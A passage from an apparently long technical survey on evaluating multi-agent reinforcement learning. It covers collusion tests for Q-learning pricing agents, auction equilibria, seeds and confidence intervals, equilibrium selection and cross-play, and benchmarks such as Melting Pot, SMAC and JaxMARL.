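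They also reproduced the response to a price cut, and found that the one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then fixed one firm's policy and computed the other's exact best response, which is a manageable single-agent problem with 225 states. Switching to the best response raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 firms were already playing a best response, and both firms were doing so in only one pair, so almost none of the pairs were at an equilibrium even though prices were high.

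Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their trained pairs were at an equilibrium along the path of normal play, with an average loss of 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the original test considered a single change of price, after which the firm returned to its learned policy. Checking single changes is enough only if the evaluator checks them in every state, including those the firms never normally reach. Otherwise, a firm might gain from a longer plan in which it enters those states and continues to play well there.

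The difference in training also explains part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the average gain from a best response fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that longer training reduces the incentive to deviate without removing it.

Several further tests cast doubt on the idea that the firms had learned to punish deviations:

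- Forcing a firm to raise its price to the monopoly level produced the same drop and recovery in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.
- In 89% of pairs, every one of the 225 states led back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.
- When a firm faced a scripted opponent that cooperated until the first price cut and then punished forever, 77% of firms cut their price within four periods.
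- When firms from different training runs met, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

The firms could have learned to punish, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote working punishment policies by hand in tables of the same size. They conclude that prices stayed high because the firms had stopped exploring and never tried the profitable deviations.

This evidence concerns fixed policies in one simulated market. Calvano and colleagues had found that firms with new partners could partly restore high prices if they kept learning, although this took tens of thousands of periods. A high index therefore still indicates harm to customers, but it cannot show on its own what keeps prices high.

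Other work supports separating these two questions. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that firms that keep charging a high price without any threat of retaliation are at a Nash equilibrium only if that price is already an equilibrium of the one-shot game. With permanent retaliation, the same price can be an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment in which Q-learners without memory charged competitive prices when they could see what every price would have earned, but high prices when they saw only what their own price earned. Firms without memory cannot punish anyone, so the high prices came from estimation errors.

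In the price-cut test, some reduction in price by a rival firm is ordinary competition, not punishment. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), which studies markets with language-model agents, reports that in the same pricing game a firm that only maximises its immediate profit would match roughly 40% of a rival's cut. For a related trading game, the paper reports both a collusion index and the gain from a best-response deviation, so readers can judge the level of cooperation and its stability separately.

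The choice of equilibrium for the zero point matters here too. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* (2026) derives the equilibria and the collusive outcome of its pricing game. With two firms, one version of the game has several one-shot equilibria, and the learners appear to find the one that is best for both firms. This result would count as collusion on an index with its zero at the lowest-price equilibrium, although neither firm could gain by changing its price. With three firms and the parameters tested, only the lowest price is an equilibrium, and the learners converge to it.

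Results also depend on the learning set-up. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200 without lengthening training, and the average index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learners that explore enough do not collude at all. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains that exploration can hinder collusion because a rival choosing prices at random doesn't react to anyone's behaviour, so a firm cannot learn that a price cut will bring retaliation. The 2025 review also notes that there is little evidence that real firms use Q-learning widely, so the index values from these experiments are weak evidence about existing markets.

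A test that tries only a few deviations can mislead in other games too. Pant and Yu checked their environments by letting one agent defect in various ways while the others contributed half of their maximum. The defector did not profit at its partners' expense in any of their 504 tests of a sudden switch to defection. In the team-production game, this result follows from the choice of baseline, because half the maximum is 25, which is already below the equilibrium effort of 34.2. With the one-step payoffs, an agent's payoff would fall from 132.0 to 128.4 if it stopped contributing, whereas it would gain by contributing more.

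### Auctions with known bidding equilibria

Auctions are useful tests because theory often gives an exact formula for how much to bid. In a sealed first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose two bidders each know only their own value for the item, and the values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each bids half its value in the Bayes–Nash equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium for players with private information.

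Such games show why researchers should report both utility loss (the auction literature's name for the deviation gain) and distance in actions. An agent can pass a strict test of utility loss while its bids differ visibly from the formula. If one bidder has a value of 0.8 and the other follows the equilibrium, the first bidder's equilibrium bid of 0.40 wins 80% of the time and earns 0.32 on average. A bid of 0.44 wins 88% of the time and earns 0.317, so a 10% error in the bid reduces the expected payoff by only 1%.

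*Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (2026) uses both kinds of test. In these auctions, bidders decide round by round whether to pay to stay in, and the seller may reimburse some of the cost. All 150 sets of learned policies met the paper's limit on utility loss, but only 141 matched the strategies derived from theory. Both counts depend partly on the paper's own thresholds.

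Some of the mismatches involve situations that bidders rarely reach. Utility loss is an average over all the ways the auction can unfold, so a large error in a situation that occurs once in a thousand auctions barely changes it. The learned policies may therefore be close to a Nash equilibrium from the start of the auction but still contain mistakes in some later states. These errors mattered little for the paper's main question, how much the seller earns. Learned revenue was within 0.0011 of the theoretical value in every run.

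When a game's equilibrium is known, researchers can check whether agents settle near it, not just whether they settle. This can reveal success that theory did not predict. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) starts from the observation that gradient-based learners reliably end up close to the unique Bayes–Nash equilibrium, even though standard theory allows outcomes far from it. The paper proposes a narrower solution concept for gradient learning and finds that, in symmetric first-price auctions, the set of outcomes this concept allows shrinks as the grid of possible bids becomes finer.

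### Seeds, confidence intervals and tuning budgets

The same algorithm can give different results when trained with different random seeds. Each training run counts as one observation of the cooperation index, even if it has four agents, because agents that learn together influence one another.

Researchers should compute deviation gains for each run before averaging. Suppose all four agents contribute 50 in half of the runs and 18.5 in the other half. The average effort is 34.2, which is the equilibrium level. But each agent could gain 3.5 by deviating in the runs at 50 and 4.3 in the runs at 18.5, so no run is near an equilibrium.

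The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary. If the cooperation index has a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.19 on either side of the mean with five runs and 0.06 with thirty. Five runs would be enough to distinguish an index of 0.70 from 0, but not from 0.60.

Training with only a few seeds can also miss a whole type of outcome. Pant and Yu trained each algorithm with seven seeds. When they used ten seeds in one environment, the average returns of four algorithms fell by 59% to 93%. Individual returns appeared to form two groups, one of a few thousand and another above 40,000, so hardly any run had a return near the average. A statistical test supported two groups for two of the algorithms but not for a third. Pant and Yu describe the third algorithm's returns as a single, highly variable group, but with only 16 runs the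 test could easily have missed a second one.

Tuning creates a different bias. If researchers try 50 settings and report the best result, part of its advantage is luck, so Rudolph and colleagues retrained their selected settings with new seeds. Algorithms also need comparable tuning budgets. Pant and Yu keep each algorithm's settings the same in every environment, mostly at the defaults from the original papers, to avoid favouring any algorithm in a particular environment. This can still favour algorithms whose defaults happen to suit the games. In the study by Rudolph and colleagues, the best weights on the randomisation bonus were at least five times the largest library default, so a comparison at default settings could have made the generic methods look much weaker than they are.

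## Scoring when there are many equilibria or equilibrium is the wrong target

NashConv gives the same perfect score to agents at a game's best equilibrium and to agents at its worst. In some games, an agent can also earn much more by abandoning equilibrium play. So even an evaluator with a complete list of equilibria has to decide which outcomes count as success.

### Settling for the safer equilibrium

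In the Climbing game, which Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced in 1998, learners can miss the best outcome even though their interests are identical. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the same payoff, which depends on the two choices.

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
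| First agent plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If the agents don't randomise, the game has two equilibria. Both playing A pays 11, and both playing B pays 7.

Untrained agents choose more or less at random. Against a random partner, the first agent can expect −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C. The second agent also does best with C, so both drift towards C and receive 5. The second agent can then raise the payoff to 6 by switching to B, and the first agent can raise it to 7 by switching to B too. They get stuck there because an agent that tries A alone lowers the payoff from 7 to −30. If its partner plays only A or B, the first agent does best with A only when the partner plays A more than about 77% of the time.

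Exploration can stop the agents even earlier. Suppose the first agent usually plays C but tries A and B equally often. If A and B together make up more than 8% of its actions, the second agent does better by staying with C, and the payoff remains at 5.

*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) proposes an algorithm that avoids this trap. During training, each agent values an action as if its partner would respond in the way that is best for that agent. In the Climbing game, the first agent therefore values A at 11, B at 7 and C at 6, however its partner currently behaves. The assumption is reasonable in no-conflict games, in which all players most prefer the same outcomes.

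They compared the algorithm with seven others in three matrix games and three grid-world tasks, using five seeds. Only Pareto Actor-Critic reached a best equilibrium in all three matrix games. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, failed in both the two-agent and three-agent versions of the Climbing game. Friends Q-learning, an older method that makes the same optimistic assumption, solved both versions but failed in the Penalty game, which has two equally good equilibria. Its agents sometimes chose actions from different equilibria and received −100.

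Christianos and colleagues also tested all 21 structurally distinct two-by-two no-conflict games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. Pareto Actor-Critic and Friends Q-learning found the best equilibrium of every game with every seed. Fifteen of the games have only one equilibrium, which makes this result less impressive. Two ordinary learning algorithms consistently solved 18 of the 21. In each of the other three, at least one player expects the same payoff from both actions against a partner who acts at random, so luck early in training may determine which outcome the agents settle on.

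The same optimism backfires when interests conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, an agent that expects its partner to do whatever is best for the agent values cooperation at 3 and defection at 4, so it defects.

### Incompatible ideas of a fair split

Optimistic agents would also fail in the following version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers.

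| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each would choose its own favourite, and both would get nothing.

Going to the same concert is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, whichever concert the players choose. If the game is repeated, at least three agreements are defensible. Always choosing Bach gives the highest total payoff per round (5), always choosing Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the most (2), and alternating gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, mutual cooperation is best by all three criteria.

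*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) argues that this makes social dilemmas too easy as tests of cooperation. For example, two companies might separately train agents to negotiate for them. Both agents could be willing to cooperate but have different ideas of what is fair.

Testing agents only with their training partners (self-play) cannot reveal this problem, so evaluators also need cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play each other. In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft of this work, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues used both tests on LOLA, described earlier, and amTFT in the repeated concert game, with 40 training runs for each set-up. An amTFT agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen measure of group welfare, and punishes a partner that departs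 from it. Some amTFT agents maximised the total payoff, and others also penalised inequality.

| Agents | Average payoffs in self-play | Average payoffs in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| amTFT, both maximising the total | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| amTFT, both penalising inequality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each | not applicable | 0.00, 0.00 |

The LOLA agents received no fairness principle, but their runs ended close to one of the three agreements above. Their payoffs fell by about half when they played with partners from other runs (cross-play). LOLA agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma still cooperated in cross-play, so the conflict over how to split the gains seems to have caused the drop.

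Stastny and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in a grid-world game about collecting coins. Some coins require both agents and produce the highest total, but benefit one agent more than the other. An agent can collect the others alone. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the agents reached the best outcome under one of the two welfare measures. When one amTFT agent maximised the total and the other penalised inequality, they scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 with the roles reversed, so the average of 0.52 would describe neither case. A likely reason for the low score is that the disadvantaged agent sometimes takes a coin alone to reduce the inequality, and a partner that maximises only the total punishes this as defection. With the roles reversed, the disadvantaged agent has no reason to do this.

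Stastny and colleagues then let agents accept either measure and switch when their partner was following the other one. Letting one agent do this raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

A stubborn partner can always get its preferred agreement from a flexible agent. In the concert game, the second player gets 2 instead of 1 by insisting on Stravinsky. A pair of flexible agents is therefore not at an equilibrium, although such agents cooperate with the widest range of partners. An evaluator who looked only at deviation gains would give them a lower score.

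### Safe play that earns nothing

Rock-Paper-Scissors has only one equilibrium, so there is no need to select among several. The equilibrium strategy, choosing each move with equal probability, breaks even on average against every opponent, even weak ones that another strategy could exploit, such as one that always plays rock.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measures this loss using 43 programs from tournaments that Darse Billings ran around 2000. Some of the programs were deliberately weak. A match lasts 1,000 throws, each worth 1, 0 or −1. The benchmark records an agent's average score against the whole population and its average loss to the program that beats it most heavily. The combined score is the first number minus the second.

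| Player | Average score | Largest loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of the second tournament | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder, winner of the first | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL, a learning agent | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla, a language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| PhasenBott, a tournament entry | 232.2 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Random play | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
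| Always rock | −610.1 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.1 |

Neither average score nor largest loss is enough alone. Random play's largest loss is smaller than any other program's, but it wins almost nothing, and it came 17th of the 43 on the combined score. PhasenBott had the third-highest average score among the tournament programs, but one opponent beat it by more than 100 throws per match.

Most agents that trained only against copies of themselves learned little about exploiting others. R-NaD, an algorithm designed to converge to equilibrium, had combined scores between −50 and −25. Lanctot and colleagues report 8.1 as the best combined score for their basic reinforcement learners, but that agent's listed average score and largest loss give −9.1. The next best of these learners scored 7.6. A group of algorithms that adjust to the opponent during the match did much better, with combined scores of up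 to 148.5.

PopRL did best among the learning agents, but it was trained against the same 43 programs that were later used to test it. A similar agent scored about 220 per match after training against all of them, but only 120 to 130 against ten programs left out of its training. Part of PopRL's advantage may therefore come from having trained against its test opponents.

An agent's largest loss is also only a lower limit on how exploitable it is, since it is measured against just 43 opponents. Chinchilla, for example, predicted its opponent's next move from the history of play and chose the move that would beat it. It did not randomise, so an opponent able to run the same model could win all 1,000 throws.

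### What multi-agent learning is for

Whether a program should play safely or take advantage of weak opponents depends on its purpose. Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager pressed this point in a 2007 essay titled "If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?" They objected that researchers often tried to make algorithms converge to equilibrium without explaining why this was worth achieving, and they distinguished five possible aims:

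- computing the solutions of a game;
- describing how people or other natural agents learn;
- finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with one another;
- designing agents that pursue a common goal;
- designing an agent that earns a high reward among other learners.

Convergence to an equilibrium is direct evidence of success only for the first aim. A model of human learning, for instance, should reproduce people's mistakes, even if they prevent it from converging.

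The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the essay with several replies. Peter Stone replied that multi-agent learning covers more than game theory can usefully describe. He added that whether it would work in complex settings was an open question. Geoffrey Gordon added two aims that come before any learning, modelling the problem and designing the interaction. He also proposed the more demanding goal of finding algorithms that reach the equilibria best for everyone when playing against a wide range of opponents.

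In *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2008, posted publicly in 2014), Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown adopted the fifth aim and judged algorithms mainly by average reward. They paired 11 algorithms in every combination on 600 two-player matrix games, making 72,600 matches of 100,000 rounds each. They rescaled payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and scored only the last 10,000 rounds of each match.

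Plain Q-learning, which treats the opponent as part of a noisy environment, did remarkably well:

- Its average reward was 0.714, compared with 0.710 for the runner-up, a gradient method called RVσ(t), and 0.480 for random play. The gap between the first two was not statistically significant.
- It had the lowest regret, 0.008 per round. Regret is the extra reward that the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves.
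- It earned less than a player can guarantee itself in only 1.8% of matches, compared with 7.4% for the next best algorithm.

The AWESOME algorithm was designed to converge to equilibrium against copies of itself. In the study by Zawadzki and colleagues, it nearly always did, but it earned lower rewards against copies of itself than against other opponents. They could therefore rule out failed convergence as the cause of the low rewards. The version they tested aimed for the first equilibrium that a solver found, even if another was better for both players.

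Low regret can also be misleading. In the Traveler's Dilemma, players do better collectively by making high claims, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is one of the worst outcomes. For all but one algorithm, higher regret in this game was associated with higher reward.

The comparison doesn't show that Q-learning is better in general. Zawadzki and colleagues mostly used published settings without tuning them, and the inventors of one method had chosen its settings to produce smooth graphs. Q-learning had only three settings, all easy to choose. More than half of the games had a single equilibrium, which means many of them did not test equilibrium selection. The study also predates deep reinforcement learning.

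Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, found no overall winner among five algorithms. Their main test used all 57 structurally distinct two-by-two games in which the players have different favourite outcomes. The algorithms' average payoffs were statistically indistinguishable, perhaps because four of the five were variants of Q-learning, but their rankings depended on the criterion. CJAL, which learns how its partner's actions vary with its own, reached Pareto-optimal outcomes most often (80.5% of matches) and equilibria least often (84.7%). WOLF-PHC, which learns faster when it is losing, reached Pareto-optimal outcomes least often (76.4%) and equilibria most often (90.5%).

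Nash Q-learning computes an equilibrium and plays its part regardless of what its partner does, which achieves little if the partner isn't playing the corresponding part. Its rate of reaching an equilibrium was the second lowest, at 87.2%.

### Reporting which equilibria agents reach

When a game's equilibria are known, a report of results should list them with their payoffs and state how many training runs ended at each one and how many at none. Suppose 30 pairs of agents train on the Climbing game, and 3 pairs end at a payoff of 11, 18 at 7 and 9 at 5. Their average payoff is 6.8, which could suggest that they all settled near the equilibrium with a payoff of 7. The counts show that a tenth of the pairs found the best outcome and almost a third reached no equilibrium.

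Such counts need a reasonable number of runs. If a learner reaches some equilibrium 10% of the time, five runs have a 59% chance of missing it, and thirty runs have a 4% chance. When there are too many equilibria to list, as in the team-production game or most repeated games, the evaluator can group them by total effort or average payoff.

The counts also help predict cross-play results. If the runs divide evenly between two incompatible equilibria, half of randomly chosen pairs will clash, compared with 32% if the runs divide 80 to 20. Cross-play still needs to be tested directly, because agents that behave identically with their own partners may react differently to an unfamiliar partner's unexpected move.

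Evaluators should publish the results of individual pairings as well as the average. In the team-production game, suppose one run ends with efforts of (50, 50, 37, 0) and another with (37, 0, 50, 50). Both are equilibria, with an average payoff of 161 per agent. Combining the first two agents of the first run with the last two of the second gives efforts of 50 each, which is the joint optimum, with a payoff of 205 per agent. The remaining four agents contribute (37, 0, 37, 0), and their average payoff is only 109. The cross-play average is 157, close to the 161 of self-play, even though neither new team is near an equilibrium.

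Cross-play between runs of a single algorithm can also be too easy. The amTFT agents that maximised total reward did almost as well with partners from other runs as with their own, but got nothing when their partners penalised inequality. The pairings should include agents trained with other algorithms and other definitions of fairness. They should also include fixed opponents of varying skill, as in the Rock-Paper-Scissors benchmark, if the claim is about earning a high reward among unfamiliar agents.

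## Testing in grid worlds and game engines whose equilibria are unknown

Evaluators often have to rely on matches against fixed opponents in a grid world or game engine, because nobody can compute the equilibria or the joint optimum. In a small game, such matches only supplement those calculations. The evaluator can still measure how much reward agents earn with particular partners and compare it with what other agents earn in the same position. Melting Pot, the suite of grid worlds described earlier, standardizes this comparison.

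### How a Melting Pot test works

Melting Pot tests agents in a familiar environment with unfamiliar partners. The environment, called a substrate, consists of a map, its objects and its rules. Researchers may train their agents, called the focal population, on the substrate by any method and for any length of time. In the test, these agents share the substrate with a background population that Melting Pot's designers trained separately. A substrate with a particular background population is called a scenario. No agent learns during the test, and the score is the average return of the focal agents alone.

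Leibo and colleagues built the background agents, or bots, to behave in specified ways. They rewarded each bot for particular events during training, and sometimes used a short program to combine several learned behaviours. In Clean Up, for example, one bot cleans the river only if other players are cleaning. They then tested each candidate bot in 10 to 30 episodes and rejected any that did not behave as intended.

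The task is like that of a company that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be rare or common on the road. The bots outnumber the focal agents in visitor mode, while the focal agents are the majority in resident mode. In universalization mode there are no bots, and copies of a single focal agent fill every position.

The four-player team-production game shows how much the mode matters. Suppose one policy always contributes the maximum of 50 and another always contributes nothing.

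| Test | Payoff of a focal agent that contributes 50 | Payoff of a focal agent that contributes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor: one focal agent, three bots that contribute 50 | 205.0 | 208.5 |
| Resident: three focal agents, one bot that contributes 0 | 158.5 | 0 |
| Universalization: four copies of the focal agent | 205.0 | 0 |

The free rider does slightly better as a visitor, but earns nothing when it meets other free riders. An average over scenarios therefore depends on how many scenarios of each kind the suite contains.

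Returns also differ in scale from one scenario to another, so Leibo and colleagues convert them to a performance score:

(agent's return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return),

where the lowest and highest are those of the worst and best agents tested in that scenario. In the visitor test above, a policy that picks its effort at random averages about 207.1. If these were the only three policies tested, the free rider would score 1, the random policy 0.6 and the full contributor 0. The score magnifies a payoff difference of 3.5 and leaves out the harm to the bots, which earn 158.5 each with the free rider instead of 205.0.

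The cooperation index described earlier has theoretical reference points at both ends, but this score depends on the worst and best agents tested. If the worst agent earns 10 and the best earns 50, an agent that earns 40 scores 0.75. Adding a new agent that earns 90 would lower that score to 0.375, even though the agent that earned 40 had not changed.

Leibo and colleagues tried to find the top of the scale by training "exploiters" directly on each test scenario, but these agents were not always the best. In some scenarios, the bots were too strong for the exploiters to learn against from the start. In Clean Up and one of the apple-harvesting games, several exploiters had to cooperate with one another, but each was maximising its own reward. A score of 1 therefore doesn't mean that an agent has done as well as possible.

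### Collective reward and unfamiliar partners

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on 21 substrates. They also trained a "prosocial" version of each to maximise the players' average reward, except in zero-sum games, where that average is always zero. Overall, the prosocial versions scored lower in the test scenarios than the selfish ones.

The training results help separate two possible reasons for a low score. In Bach or Stravinsky, as in the Stag Hunt described earlier, two of the prosocial algorithms had learned to cooperate in training but not to protect themselves against defectors. In other games, the prosocial agents may have learned less. When everyone receives the same reward, an agent has difficulty telling which of its actions helped, and it can collect reward while others do the work.

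The main score counts only the focal agents' returns, but the bots earned more on average when they played with prosocial agents. It is therefore safer to conclude that prosocial training often made agents worse at protecting their own returns than that it made them worse partners. The evidence is limited because Leibo and colleagues trained each version only once per substrate.

### Version 2.0 and the contest

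In Melting Pot 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues added support for games in which players have different roles. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, they trained separate agents as fans of each composer. They also increased training runs per substrate from one to three. They kept the focal agents' average return as the main measure, partly because the total return of all players is always zero in the zero-sum games. They recommend the bots' returns as a secondary measure, since harm to the bots may indicate how agents would affect people.

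Some results on Melting Pot's substrates were obtained without this procedure. *CoDreamer* (2024) gave all agents the sum of everyone's rewards and evaluated them only in the original games, without the held-out scenarios. This is a reasonable way to study teamwork, but it removes both the conflict of interest and the unfamiliar partners.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that tested the full procedure more rigorously. Participants submitted agents for four substrates with seven to sixteen players. They could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers then ranked 23 teams on 51 held-out scenarios, with 80 episodes each. Eight teams scored above 1, which here meant beating the best earlier baseline.

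According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the winning team used no learning and wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate. In Territory: Rooms, where players claim walls and can eliminate one another, its agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. They identified any neighbour that didn't perform the same sequence as a bot and attacked it if they could reach it. In Clean Up, the agents lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners while the others on the wall harvested apples.

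Because of these clever rules, the test partly measured how well agents recognised strangers rather than how well they cooperated with them. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, especially when the teams used hand-written policies. In one recorded episode, two focal agents eliminated the only bot and then shared the territory.

The held-out scenarios were also partly familiar to the teams. They came from the same general classes as the public ones, and teams had received scores on 12 of the 51 during a ten-day practice phase, when they could still adjust their agents. Trivedi and colleagues suggest using more varied scenarios, ranking teams on each substrate separately and adding measures of social welfare.

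The organisers planned a successor contest for agents based on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) presents its results. Concordia is a simulator in which agents interact in natural language. The evaluation measures how well they find mutual gains across a variety of partners and situations.

### Which abilities the high scores reflect

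*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the Melting Pot contest to find out whether high-scoring agents were good at cooperating. The organisers had labelled each scenario with its social demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the 16 demands, after removing duplicates and those that were not associated with lower scores.

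For each submission, they estimated an ability θ for every demand and a single "base chance" ρ, which describes how well the submission does when a demand is absent. The expected score in a scenario is the product of seven numbers, one for each demand:

- θ for that demand, if the scenario makes it;
- ρ, if the scenario doesn't.

The expected score in a scenario with none of the seven demands is therefore ρ⁷, which is 0.70 when the base chance ρ is 0.95 and 0.32 when ρ is 0.85.

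High-scoring submissions tended to have a high base chance. Some lower-scoring ones had higher estimated abilities to reciprocate, follow conventions and deal with newcomers. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading teams plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability.

This fits the organisers' account of the winner, but the estimates are rough. Some demands occurred in only a few scenarios, and several always occurred together, so no analysis of these data could separate their effects. The model also doesn't account for which substrate a scenario uses. Since the top two teams did very well in some substrates and badly in others, a high base chance could partly reflect skill at a particular game. The test of the model's predictions was also fairly easy, because Tešić and colleagues appear to have split blocks of episodes, rather than whole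 scenarios, between training and test data. The model therefore mostly had to predict further results from scenarios already in its training data.

### StarCraft teams that hardly needed to look

SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark described earlier, is a simple test despite its sophisticated engine. It has 14 battle scenarios, in which each learning agent controls one unit. Because the agents share one reward, the scenarios test teamwork and not how agents deal with conflicting interests.

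The earlier finding that policies can win many of these battles without observing them comes from *SMACv2*. The paper trained some policies on the usual observations and others on only the agent's identity and the current time step. It used MAPPO and QMIX, which combines the agents' individual value estimates into one for the team, and ran each algorithm with three training seeds. Map names usually describe the armies, so 8m_vs_9m has eight marines fighting nine.

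| Result without the usual observations | Maps |
|---|---|
| MAPPO won as often as with full observations | bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, 2s3z |
| MAPPO won much less often than with full observations, but its win rate was still high | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| MAPPO fell short, but QMIX did well | 2c_vs_64zg, MMM2 |
| Neither algorithm learned a good policy | 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m |

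The restricted policies could win because the units and their starting positions never changed, and little else was random. If the same actions always lead to the same result, a team can repeat a sequence that worked before. It might appear to concentrate its fire on one enemy at a time without having learned when to do so.

However, the policies still received the list of actions available to them at each step. In SMAC, an attack is available only when its target is within range, so some of the policies' success may come from information in this list.

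A second experiment supports the main conclusion. The designers trained a network to predict the value estimates of QMIX teams that won almost every battle, while hiding all the features of the battle from the network. The error was less than 10% in all but two scenarios. This suggests that even the successful teams met only a narrow range of situations.

### What procedural generation repairs and what it leaves open

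SMACv2 addresses the problem by drawing new teams and starting positions for every episode. Each army contains a random mixture of three unit types. In some battles the two sides start in mirrored positions, and in others the enemies surround the learning team. SMACv2 also gives units more realistic sight and attack ranges. A policy that relied on the time step failed to learn to play well on any of the new maps, which is good evidence that memorising a sequence of actions no longer works.

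Because the test battles come from the same distribution as the training battles, a high score shows that agents can handle new combinations of familiar elements, but not that they could handle a new unit type or a different opponent.

Even with random generation, nobody knows how many battles a perfect team would win. After 10 million training steps, the algorithms won roughly half of the battles on maps with equal armies, and very few when 20 units faced 23. The low win rate against larger armies could reflect poor learning, battles that are nearly impossible to win, or both. MAPPO was still improving on some maps when training ended, so limited training explains at least part of the shortfall there.

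In a mixed-motive game, procedural generation can change the incentives without anyone noticing. Suppose a program generates versions of the team-production game by drawing productivity at random between 20 and 40, instead of fixing it at 25. Above about 28, an extra unit of effort always raises the payoff of the agent that makes it, so selfish agents contribute the maximum and there is no dilemma. About 60% of the generated games would be like this, so a high average level of cooperation would be weak evidence of how agents resolve conflicts of interest. The formula makes this problem easy to find. A generator that varied the layout of Clean Up could have the same effect, but its designer would need a separate way to [estimate each map's incentives].

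### Faster suites

Slow engines limit how thoroughly researchers can test their algorithms. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 75 papers in which half used only one environment and another 30% used two. It presents popular environments rewritten in JAX, a Python library that can run many copies of a program at once on a graphics processor. In one simple environment, JaxMARL completed 1,024 training runs in 198 seconds, whereas an older library took 70 minutes for a single run. At JaxMARL's speed, a researcher can easily run enough seeds to see an outcome that occurs in only a tenth of runs.

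A faster version of a game may differ from the original. SMAX, JaxMARL's replacement for SMAC, doesn't use the StarCraft engine, and its enemies follow different rules. Fast environments also don't always require agents to use observations. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) tested agents in MABrax, JaxMARL's set of robot-control tasks. Agents that received no observations, not even the time step, still earned substantial returns in a range of configurations.

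*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi et al., 2025) used the same approach for nine social dilemmas, most of them adapted from Melting Pot. A billion steps of a simple coin-collecting game take about 3 hours, compared with 150 or 1,300 hours in Melting Pot 2.0, depending on which of two common training libraries is used. The speedup comes from running many copies in parallel, since a single copy of the coin game is about six times slower than the original.

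They used this speed to vary how much weight agents give to one another's rewards. At a sharing ratio of 0.5, for example, a reward to another player counts half as much for an agent as the same reward to itself. The table gives average returns in four of the environments.

| Environment | Own reward only | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Fully shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
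| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Some sharing helped in every environment, but the best amount varied. In Coop Mining, where players earn more by mining gold together than by mining iron alone, a ratio of 0.25 produced nearly all the improvement. In Gift Refinement, where tokens become more valuable when players give them away, anything less than full sharing led to a large loss.

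Full sharing was not the best choice in Clean Up. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents learn more easily which actions are useful if they keep some individual reward. Results for the intermediate ratios varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 340 at 0.5 and 410 at 0.75), so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

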